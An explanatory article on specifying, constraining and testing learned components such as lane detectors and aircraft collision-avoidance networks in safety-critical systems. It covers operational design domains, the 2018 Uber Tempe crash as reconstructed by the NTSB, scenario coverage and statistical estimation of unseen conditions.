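# Specifying, Constraining and Testing Learned Components in Safety-Critical Systems

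## What changes when part of a safety-critical system is learned?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, railway signalling and car brakes. Engineers have become very good at building them. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies consensus study of machine learning in such systems, reports that the fatality risk in commercial jet aviation was 0.11 per million flights in 2022, a rate at which a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The methods behind this record depend on somebody writing down what each part must do and then checking that the part does it.

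A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers give a program, usually a neural network, many examples and adjust its numerical parameters until its outputs mostly match the right answers, rather than writing rules for turning inputs into outputs.

Lane centring is an everyday example. Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *Lane centring* describes a system that uses cameras or other inputs to hold a car in the middle of its lane. Unlike lane-keeping assist, it steers continuously, and it needs visible lane markings in good condition. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) traces how developers of such driver aids moved from hand-written rules for finding edges in an image to learned detectors.

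*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple lane-keeping system for a US highway. A camera supplies images to a lane detector, the only learned component, which marks the lane lines. A lane tracker uses the marks to estimate how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and it extrapolates from earlier images when the current one shows no lines. A controller then sets the steering angle. The car travels at a constant 31 metres per second (about 70 mph). It is 1.8 metres wide and the lanes are 3.7 metres wide, so a centred car has 95 centimetres to spare on each side.

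### The ordinary safety process

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. They call a system safe when its risk falls below a level that society tolerates. That level differs between passenger and military jets, and engineers, companies, regulators and the public negotiate where to set it.

The work starts with hazard analysis. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car leaving its lane unintentionally. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) analysed the hazards of a generic lane-centring system for the US road-safety regulator, following ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. They combined three methods. In a hazard and operability study, analysts consider what happens if each function is missing, excessive or mistimed.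 In a failure modes and effects analysis, they trace the consequences of the ways parts can fail. In systems-theoretic process analysis, they treat the whole system as a control loop and look for commands that are unsafe in some context, even if no part has failed. One of the resulting hazards is too little steering correction while the system is engaged, so that the car leaves the lane or the road.

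Next, engineers assess the risk of each hazard by rating how often a car is in a situation where the hazard matters, how bad the injuries could be and how easily the driver could still control the car. Together, the ratings give an integrity level, which determines how rigorous the development must be. The engineers then write the requirements. Becker and colleagues ended up with 5 safety goals for the vehicle, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones, spread over the control module, the lane sensors, the driver's controls, the power supply and other parts.

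Designers build to these requirements, adding backups and safe states where a single part is not dependable enough. Verification then checks that the product meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification serves the real purpose. Engineers draw this sequence as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left arm, implementation is at the bottom, and testing moves up the right arm from single components to the whole system. After release, the operator maintains the system and monitors it for anomalies and wear. In many industries, the developer also assembles the evidence into a structured argument called a safety case.

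This lets an engineer trace a line of code in a conventional component to the requirement it serves, and from there to a hazard.

### What learning breaks

The first difficulty is the specification. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception in automated driving, notes that developers choose machine learning for these tasks because the tasks are hard to specify. No one can write down which patterns of pixels make up a lane line in rain, at dusk, or on patched concrete, so even a more careful team couldn't supply the missing specification. According to the National Academies, the training examples take its place. They are always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible image, and safety then rests on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get an output between theirs. Some learning algorithms don't reliably behave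 that way.

Shahbeigi and colleagues give an example of a lane-detection requirement written in the usual style, using a standard template. It requires the detector to send the tracker any lane positions it finds, as long as the markings are visible. A detector that puts every line a metre too far left meets this requirement, because it doesn't specify how large an error is acceptable, how often, for how many images in a row, or what counts as visible. A usable requirement has to give numbers for these, and each of its assumptions, such as those about the data, becomes a separate requirement.

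A learned component also keeps producing some wrong outputs after everyone has done their job properly, whereas a wrong output in conventional software is a bug that the team finds and removes. Inspecting the component doesn't help much, because engineers cannot identify gaps in its competence by reading millions of parameters.

This leads to a kind of harm that the older standards did not cover. For example, a lane detector might mistake a strip of road tar in low sun for a lane line and the car might steer towards the verge, even though the camera and processor work and the code runs as its programmers intended. Engineers call this shortfall a functional insufficiency, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also separates these problems from faults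 in its workflow. It handles hardware failures and software bugs under ISO 26262, and uses a different process for expected deviations of the algorithms from their requirements, which it calls performance insufficiencies. Developers describe these deviations with quantitative variables and accept them only if the safety concept covers them and a later statistical analysis confirms that it does.

### Why learned components err

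The National Academies formally found that learned components have significant error rates, which they attribute to incomplete sensing of the environment and the statistical nature of learning.

Sensing limits what a learned component can detect, because better learning cannot recover information that never reached the sensor. A distant object covers few pixels, and fog, snow, smoke and darkness degrade the image further. A parked van hides whatever is behind it from the camera.

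The statistical cause has several parts. Training reduces the total error over a set of examples, but rarely to zero, and even zero error on those examples would not guarantee correct results on new ones. Mathematical bounds on the error exist, but they rest on assumptions that fail in practice. Because training works on the total, it tends to favour common cases over rare ones, which are often the ones that matter for safety. The data may have gaps, and the people who label it make mistakes, such as leaving out a box around an object or drawing it in the wrong place. A network can also learn to rely on a coincidence in the data. In one case, engineers found that a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

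The National Academies compare an image classifier that is right 97.0 percent of the time on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with an error rate of one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems that contain an algorithm. The classifier's 3 percent error rate is thirty million times that baseline. The 97.0 percent figure is for a 2019 network. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) puts the best classifiers at about 99 percent, counting an answer as right if the true label is among the top five guesses. Even a classifier with a thousandth of that error rate of about 1 percent would be wrong ten thousand times as often as the baseline allows.

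This comparison is rough because safety targets usually count failures per hour, while classifiers' scores count errors per image, and a camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. Also, not every error is dangerous. The lane tracker can compensate for a single missed line, so the concern is with errors that persist. They often do, since whatever caused an error in one image is usually still there in the next. The exact size of the gap depends on the system around the component, but there is little doubt that the gap exists, and the National Academies conclude that machine learning alone cannot close it. Engineers therefore have to design a system that meets the target even though one of its parts cannot, for example by adding radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) for when the camera fails.

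Such a design still depends on knowing where the component is weak. But the National Academies found that the evidence for learned components rests on the assumption that the training data vary in all the important ways that future inputs will, and that nobody can check this before release.

### Four tasks, and a crash

For the lane-centring car, four tasks remain. The team must describe the environment, including the roads, the weather, the condition of the markings and what other road users may do. It must set requirements for the detector that keep its errors small and brief enough for a car with 95 centimetres to spare. It must constrain the detector in operation so that a bad output does not go straight to the steering. It must also test the whole car, because the steering changes the camera's next images, and tests on stored images don't capture this effect. The tasks depend on one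 another, so a situation missing from the description will probably be missing from the requirements and the tests as well.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved failures in all four. On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an experimental automated driving system was controlling it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

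| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
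| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so nothing was broken by the standard of the older process. The impact came more than five seconds after the first detection, although the car needed only 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop from 44 mph.

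The trouble began with the description of the environment. Uber's group had restricted testing to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. But according to the report, "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software predicted an object's path partly from a goal assigned to its class, so it would normally expect a vehicle in a lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still project a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The company knew about jaywalkers but had not built that knowledge into the prediction software. It trained its operators to expect them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers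 routinely.

The wrong labels need not have been fatal, because radar and lidar were detecting something in the road the whole time. But whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, and it often treated an object without a history as stationary. The planner needed to know where the object would be in two or three seconds, whatever it was, and the design made that prediction depend on a stable label from a component whose labels could be expected to change. (This reading goes a little beyond the NTSB's, which describes functional limitations whose risk the company failed to manage.) The classifier's errors were ordinary, but the design decision to discard earlier positions made them dangerous.

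The constraints should have caught what perception missed. The design defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back the brakes for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber's group had chosen this delay out of concern that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the system would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Even without the delay, the car could not have reached the maximum permitted braking before the collision, because that takes 1.4 seconds at the permitted rate and only 1.2 seconds remained.

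Two other safeguards, Volvo's own emergency braking and the human operator, were also out of action. Volvo's braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The operator was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that would have prevented the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight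 of operators as contributing factors. It also pointed to research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer, so a design that relies on a single observer as its last safeguard has a known weakness.

Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, but this testing of the whole system had not led the company to provide for a pedestrian crossing midblock. After the crash, the company added that provision, made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, removed the braking delay and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, to 20 metres per second cubed. It then replayed the event in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and braked in time to avoid her.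 This was the company's own simulation of a single event, which its engineers by then knew in detail. Still, a simulated or staged midblock crossing at night, run before March 2018, could have exposed the same weakness without putting anyone in the road.

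## How is the operating environment written down?

The limits that Uber's group set on routes, speed, and heavy rain or snow amount to a simple operational design domain (ODD). An ODD describes the conditions that the whole system is designed for. Developers derive requirements and tests from it, drivers need it to know when they may switch the system on, and regulators need it to know what a safety claim covers. A line or two about speed and weather is too vague for any of these uses. It doesn't define how much rain counts as heavy, and it doesn't prompt anyone to ask about people crossing between junctions.

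### A tree of attributes

Standards bodies have therefore agreed on a list of things for designers to consider. BSI (2020), the UK's national standards body, published the first such list for automated driving, PAS 1883. ISO (2023) drew on it for the international standard ISO 34503, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying that standard.

The list is a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as the type of road, its bends, lanes, signs, edges and surface, and any junctions or roadworks. A traffic light counts as scenery even though it changes colour. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light, and radio and satellite connections. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the automated vehicle itself. The branches divide further, for instance from weather to rainfall, and the designer writes a permitted value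 or range at the end of each one.

A short ODD for the lane-centring car might look like this. The road type, lane width, speed and exclusion of overtaking come from Shahbeigi and colleagues, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Branch | Attribute | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Include | US highway |
| Scenery | Lane width | Include | 3.7 m |
| Scenery | Radius of bends | Include | 320 m or more |
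| Scenery | Lane markings | Include | Lines on both sides, no gap over 29 m |
| Scenery | Junctions, toll plazas, roadworks | Exclude | Any |
| Environment | Rainfall | Include | Up to 4 mm per hour |
| Environment | Snowfall | Exclude | Any |
| Environment | Visibility | Include | 500 m or more |
| Environment | Sun less than 10° above the horizon | Conditional | Include only if the road is dry |
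| Dynamic elements | Cars, trucks, motorcycles | Include | Any |
| Dynamic elements | Pedestrians, cyclists | Exclude | Any |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed | Include | 31 m/s |
| Dynamic elements | Overtaking | Exclude | Any |

Some of these values follow from the design of the car. Shahbeigi and colleagues limit its acceleration to 3 metres per second squared. If that limit applies to cornering, the tightest bend the car can take at 31 metres per second has a radius of 31² ÷ 3, or about 320 metres. They also let the lane tracker extrapolate for at most 0.94 seconds when it has no current lines, and the car covers 29 metres in that time. The camera can often see past a gap in the lines of that length, so this limit is cautious. Rainfall has no such formula, so the team has to find out by testing where the detector begins to fail.

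The table includes a row on low sun because a plain list of ranges permits every combination of them. A team that lists both low sun and rain as allowed also allows low sun on a wet road, where glare can hide the paint. ISO's format provides conditional statements for such cases.

Pedestrians can still walk onto a highway when the ODD excludes them. ISO distinguishes the ODD, which specifies the system, from the target operational domain, which describes the real place where the system will run. In practice, no ODD covers everything that can occur there. ISO therefore calls for an objectively defined ODD boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle leaves it. In Tempe, the target domain included pedestrians crossing midblock, but Uber's group had not designed for them.

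### Adding the driver and the vehicle

Two other factors in Tempe were an operator looking at a phone and a Volvo braking system that was switched off. An ODD limited to external conditions, such as the road and the weather, cannot include either. *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* proposes a wider term, operational design condition, on the grounds that the vehicle's internal state also determines whether it can drive itself safely. ISO 34503 covers this idea in an optional annex, and China has a national standard on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45312-2025* (2025).

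OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, an unofficial project that has transcribed the standard into machine-readable form, lists 144 elements in seven categories. Five cover the environment, one the driver and passengers, and one the vehicle. A Chinese motoring account, 车圈寻访社 (2026), in *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？* ("What exactly are the operational design conditions of a self-driving car?"), gives the driver's attention, posture and seat belt as examples of occupant conditions, and the car's speed and sensor health as examples of vehicle conditions.

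The environmental elements are detailed. For lane markings, the manufacturer can state which colours, types, widths and degrees of clarity the system accepts, and how far it can drive without any. For the road surface, the entries cover the size of cracks, ruts and potholes, and coverings such as leaves, oil and standing water. The manufacturer marks elements as "allowed" or "not allowed", with limits where they apply. The system must recognise an allowed element and keep driving. An element that is not allowed must prevent activation or make the system stop driving in a controlled way.

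The most demanding clause in the Chinese rule requires the system to be able to identify every listed element continuously, whereas ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring requirements. The Chinese requirement is awkward for the lane-centring car because judging whether the markings are clear enough is much the same task as detecting them. A detector that misses a faded line may not indicate that the line is faded. The designer then has to find another source of information, such as a map of stretches with poor markings, or state the limit in terms of something the car can measure.

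A related Chinese standard, *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), permits activation only within the operational design conditions. It is a recommendation, but a mandatory standard will replace it on 1 July 2027, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

### From the whole system to the learned component

Designers describe a car's environment in terms of roads and weather, but a lane detector receives only an array of pixels. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this difference in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which sets out what it expects to require of learned components in aircraft. EASA asks for two descriptions of the environment. The operational domain, which road engineers would call the ODD, describes the conditions for the whole system. The component ODD describes them in finer detail for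 the learned component alone, because EASA considers the system-level description too coarse for choosing training data. The component ODD guides which data the team collects, how it prepares them and what it monitors in operation. The team must also trace the component ODD's parameters back to the operational domain where a counterpart exists.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) works through this step for a collision avoidance system, the pilot's last resort against a mid-air collision. The system uses the positions and movements of nearby aircraft to detect whether any is on a collision course, and if so it advises the pilot on a manoeuvre to avoid it. An existing family of such systems, ACAS X, takes its advice from precalculated tables that are so large they are hard to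 store on certified aircraft computers. A research system called PYCASX compresses the tables with neural networks, one for vertical advice and one for horizontal advice. The networks do not reproduce the tables perfectly, so the design adds small lookup tables to restore the exact advice. The other parts are conventional. GPS supplies the aircraft's own position, a radio link called ADS-B receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and a display and speaker pass the advice to the pilot.

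The operational domain has more than thirty entries under the same three branches as a road ODD. It includes one class of European airspace between 10,000 and 66,000 feet and excludes adverse weather. Both aircraft must be aeroplanes, and the radio must have a range of at least 20 nautical miles.

To derive a component ODD for the vertical network from the operational domain, the team first asked which entries mattered for vertical advice. They dropped latitude and longitude, because the network can resolve a conflict wherever it occurs. They kept the flight rules, because these affect how aircraft behave and therefore what kinds of encounter appear in the data. Next, they converted the remaining quantities into the form the network receives. Finally, they examined the sensors, diagrammed everything involved in an encounter, and checked an existing dataset to look for conditions that matter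 to the component but were missing from the operational domain.

| Quantity | Operational domain (whole system) | Component ODD (vertical network) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft for each aircraft | Difference between the aircraft, −10,000 to 10,000 ft |
| Vertical speed | −5,000 to 5,000 ft per minute | Same |
| Horizontal airspeed | 0 to 600 knots | Dropped |
| Latitude and longitude | Whole globe | Dropped |
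| Own aircraft's ability to climb or descend | At least 2,000 ft per minute | Same |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | Not listed | 0 to 60 seconds |
| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 seconds |
| GPS error | Not listed | None |

The altitude row shows how a component's input range can follow from the system's limits. The network covers at most the next 60 seconds. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet per minute while the other descends at the same rate, they close 10,000 feet in that time, so aircraft farther apart in altitude cannot collide within the minute. The same reasoning fits the horizontal network's range. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 600 knots, close 20 nautical miles in a minute. This is about 122,000 feet, which is the largest distance in that network's ODD and matches the minimum radio range in the operational domain.

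For a camera, the conversion is into pixels. Suppose an object one metre wide spans 20 pixels at a distance of 50 metres. A lane line 10 centimetres wide then spans 2 pixels, and a component ODD for the lane detector would have to specify whether that is enough. It would also need entries that have no counterpart in a description of the road, such as camera height, exposure and dirt on the lens.

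The last two rows of the table are the weakest part of the case study. Werner and colleagues set the pilot's reaction time to zero, following earlier research. At the maximum closing speed, a pilot who takes five seconds to respond loses more than 800 feet of vertical separation in that time. Werner and colleagues also assume perfect GPS, reasoning that only uncommon causes such as solar storms produce large errors, but this leaves out deliberate jamming and false signals. Still, a reviewer can find these assumptions and ask for better values more easily when they are listed in the table than when they appear only in the code that generates the training data.

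Werner and colleagues compare their result with an ODD for the same kind of system from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning. MLEAP's ODD has six numerical ranges. It doesn't restrict the type of aircraft, so a team following it could build its dataset entirely from helicopter data. It also omits how sharply the aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice. The argument for the longer list is persuasive, but Werner and colleagues did not train networks on data chosen with each list to see whether the longer one led to fewer errors. They validated their work by checking it themselves against EASA's objectives, and judged that it fully met eight of eleven requirements and partly met the other three.

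They also acknowledge that their table format has no conditional statements. For example, it can't restrict a range of values to flights under one set of flight rules, so it permits combinations the designers may not have intended.

### From conditions to scenarios

An ODD lists conditions but not events. To test a system, engineers need scenarios, which add what road users do and when. ISO recommends selecting a set of conditions from the ODD and combining them with behaviours, including undesirable ones, from a library. Engineers then write the scenario at increasing levels of detail.

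A functional scenario describes a situation in words. For example, the car is following a long bend in the rain when the right-hand line disappears for a stretch and a truck in the next lane drifts towards the car. Experts from different fields can read this and object to it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, such as a bend radius of 320 to 1,500 metres, rainfall of 0 to 4 millimetres per hour, a gap of 0 to 29 metres in the line, and a truck drifting sideways at 0 to 0.5 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes each value, such as a radius of 600 metres, rainfall of 2 millimetres per hour, a gap of 20 metres and a drift of 0.3 metres per second. A simulator or test track can run only concrete scenarios. ISO also lists an abstract level between the functional and logical levels, where engineers write the description in a formal language that a computer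 can process.

One logical scenario covers a very large number of concrete ones. Ten values for each of the four parameters give 10,000 combinations, and six parameters would give a million. ISO requires engineers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to find regions they have not tested at all. It also calls for tests outside the ODD, so the lane-centring team should also try a gap of 35 metres to check that the car responds safely when it has gone beyond its limits. Comparing scenarios with the ODD is easier if software can read the ODD, and ASAM (2025), an automotive standards organisation, has published a data format called OpenODD for this purpose.

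### How often each condition occurs

Even a complete ODD with thorough tests does not give a failure rate. For that, engineers also need an operational profile, which states how often each condition occurs in real use. If pᵢ is the share of driving time that the car spends in condition i, and rᵢ is its failure rate in that condition, then

overall failure rate = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ.

The ODD supplies the list of conditions and testing supplies estimates of the rates, but the shares have to come from the profile.

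Suppose that the lane-centring car leaves its lane once in 100,000 hours in most conditions, but once in 100 hours when heading into a low sun. An owner who spends 0.1 percent of driving time heading into a low sun can expect a failure about once in 50,000 hours. A commuter who drives west every evening and spends 5 percent of driving time heading into it can expect one about once in 2,000 hours. The commuter's failure rate is 25 times as high, although both owners have the same car and stay within its ODD. Without a profile, the developer could promise only the rate for the worst condition, once in 100 hours.

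This affects how to read a safety target. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the car's probability of leaving its safe area to be below one in 100 million per hour, "under all conditions defined in the ODD". If that is an average over all driving, nobody can check it without a profile. If the limit applies to each condition separately, no profile is needed, but the team must demonstrate the same failure rate in rare conditions, for which it has the least data.

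The statistics of machine learning have the same dependence. Werner and colleagues point out that an estimate of how well a component will do on new data is valid only if the new data come from the same distribution as the development data. Their component ODD therefore has a column for the distribution of each parameter. In the case study, they could fill it in only for parameters with a single fixed value, and the others have to wait until somebody collects the data. The operational domain specifies a maximum density of other aircraft, 0.06 per square nautical mile, but not how often the density comes near that maximum.

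Werner and colleagues also want the column to guide data collection, so that the training set contains enough sharp turns and other difficult encounters. This is sensible, but it conflicts with using the column as a record of real use. The error rate on a dataset with extra difficult encounters is not the error rate in service. To estimate the error rate in service, the team has to weight each type of encounter by its real frequency, so it needs to record the distribution of encounters both in the dataset and in service.

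A team can estimate a profile from traffic counts, weather records and the logs of earlier vehicles, but it cannot confirm the estimate before release because the profile also depends on when drivers switch the new system on.

### Covering the domain piece by piece

An ODD with dozens of attributes is too much to handle at once. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose dividing it into partial operational domains, subsets that a team adds one at a time. The team might start with a highway in sunshine and set the detector's performance requirements there. It then changes an attribute that affects the detector, such as the weather from sun to rain, to get another partial domain. Merging the two produces a tree with both sun and rain under weather. The team continues until the merged tree covers every part of the ODD that matters to the detector, and records which partial domains each requirement applies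 to.

Not every attribute needs this treatment. Road surface quality affects lane detection, but air temperature may not. The team labels such an attribute irrelevant instead of deleting it, so a reviewer can still compare the merged tree with the full ODD. Work on a new partial domain sometimes reveals an attribute that nobody had considered, and the team then has to revise the tree and the requirements.

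Working in steps makes failures easier to trace. If the detector meets its recall requirement in sunshine but misses it once the team adds rain, rain is the likely cause. The partial domains are also convenient units for an operational profile if they don't overlap, because the team can measure the failure rate in each and weight it by how often drivers encounter those conditions.

However, the merged tree can make coverage look more complete than it is. Suppose the team has examined sunshine with fresh markings, rain with fresh markings, and sunshine with worn markings. The merged tree contains sun, rain, fresh markings and worn markings, but nobody has examined worn markings in the rain. The number of unexamined combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. With ten attributes that each have three possible values, changing one at a time from a starting point gives 21 partial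 domains, while there are 59,049 possible combinations. Most of these are probably harmless, and the team can add any that look dangerous as partial domains, but only if it thinks of them.

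## How can a designer find what the description leaves out?

A description can leave out a combination of attributes or an attribute itself. The team may have listed worn markings and rain, for example, without examining them together. A computer can generate every combination of the listed attributes, so the team only has to choose which ones to test. An attribute missing from the list is harder to find, because a computer cannot generate it from the list itself. The example ODD for the lane-centring car has rows for lane markings, rainfall and low sun, but none for strips of road tar, which the detector can mistake for lane lines.

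### Unexamined combinations

Suppose an ODD has 20 attributes with four values each. That makes 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, and simulating them all at one per second would take about 35,000 years. Combinatorial testing usually requires only that every pair of values from different attributes appear together in at least one test. There are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs of attributes, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so the team has to cover 3,040 pairs of values.

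Each test fixes all 20 attributes, so it covers 190 pairs of values. If the ODD permits every combination, the team needs at least 16 tests, because any two attributes have 16 pairs of values and a test covers only one of them. It never needs more than 125. A test with random values covers, on average, one sixteenth of the pairs that are still missing, so some test must cover at least that share. If the team picks such a test every time, at most 3,040 × (15/16)¹²⁵ pairs are missing after 125 tests. That is less than one, so no pairs are missing.

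Testing every pair of values catches any failure that always happens when two particular values occur together, if the test setup can recognise the failure. It can miss a failure that needs three values, such as low sun, a wet road and worn paint. There are 72,960 combinations of three values, and a set of 40 tests can contain at most 45,600 of them. Learned components are also harder to test because they often fail only some of the time. If the detector fails in 10 percent of scenes with low sun on a wet road, a single test of that pair will probably pass. The team would need 29 tests of that pair for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure.

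Attribute values also give little information about events. Situation coverage fills this gap by measuring the share of defined situation types, such as a truck drifting towards the car in a bend, that the tests include. A speed or distance can take any number of values, so concrete tests always cover a negligible share of the possibilities. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) notes that concrete scenarios are a poor unit for measuring coverage and suggests using types of scenario, or scenes at a single instant, instead.

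*SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. Nobody has a complete list of these, so engineers measure coverage against a list that somebody wrote, and a score of 100 percent means only that they have covered everything on that list. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar criticism, that combinatorial testing lacks a systematic way to determine what coverage would be meaningful. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that even full coverage leaves the overall failure rate unknown, because that rate also depends on the operational profile.

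### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), makes the search for missing conditions part of the safety process. It divides scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour.

| Area | Example for the lane-centring car | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | Fresh markings in sunshine | Grows |
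| Known, hazardous | Low sun on a wet road | Grows with each discovery, shrinks with each fix |
| Unknown, hazardous | Tar strips, before anyone has thought of them | Shrinks |
| Unknown, not hazardous | An unfamiliar road sign that does not affect the detector | Shrinks |

Suppose a test driver reports that the car pulled towards the verge, and engineers trace this to a tar strip. The scenario moves from unknown to known, but it is still hazardous. The team then retrains the detector or excludes such roads from the ODD. Once the remaining risk is acceptable, the scenario counts as not hazardous. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

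The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how severe the harm is. Fixing a hundred very rare scenarios may therefore reduce the risk less than fixing one common one. Reichenbächer and colleagues also point out that the standard requires developers to account for dependence between a scenario and a triggering condition (the circumstance that sets off the hazardous behaviour). If the car spends 2 percent of its time in tight bends and 2 percent facing a low sun, and the two are independent, they coincide 0.04 percent of the time. On a winding road that commuters drive westward every evening, they could coincide far more often.

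The standard leaves developers a wide choice of methods. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating the residual risk, including varying the parameters of scenarios, systematically or at random. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists exploration of real-world scenarios and long-term fleet tests among the recommendations for unknown scenarios. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a related standard on test scenarios, also has an annex on constrained random testing. These methods differ in what they can find. A simulator can vary only the parameters that its programmers gave it, so if it has no tar strips, a random search will find new combinations of those parameters but will never find tar strips. Driving on real roads can reveal both new combinations and features that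 the simulator lacks.

Test data can also point to a missing attribute. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) starts with a Bayesian network, a model that links listed conditions to the probability of a sensing error. Statistical tests pick out scenes that do not fit the model, and experts examine them and propose a condition that might explain them. The team then adds that condition and tests the model again. The case study used real lidar data. For the lane detector, suppose the model predicts a missed line on 1 percent of passes over a dry road in daylight, but the detector misses the line on 8 of 100 passes over one stretch. If the model were right, the probability of 8 or more misses would be below one in 100,000, so someone should inspect the road there. The method works only if the test drives include that stretch and an expert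 recognises what is different about it.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, distinguish an inaccurate model from an incomplete one. Further observation can correct a wrong estimate of how often a detector misses pedestrians. But if the model contains only cars and pedestrians, the team has to extend it before it can represent anything else. They call this incompleteness ontological uncertainty, and illustrate it with a classifier for a world in which 60 percent of objects are cars, 30 percent are pedestrians and 10 percent are unknown. The classifier reports nothing for 4.5 percent of cars and pedestrians but for 70 percent of unknown objects, so unknown objects account for nearly two thirds of the cases in which it reports nothing. This result depends heavily on the assumed share of unknown objects. If only 1 percent of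 objects were unknown, they would account for about 14 percent of these cases.

A designer can estimate from data the probability that the next observation will belong to a type not yet seen. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose a team has sorted 10,000 observations of traffic into types, and 50 of the types occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability is then 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5 percent.

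The reason is that 50 of the 10,000 observations are the only ones of their type. If one observation were held back at random and a team had seen only the other 9,999, the one held back would be a new type 0.5 percent of the time. Algebra gives nearly the same result. A type with probability p has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ of being absent from n observations and then appearing in the next one. On average, it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the estimate, which is slightly more. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n.

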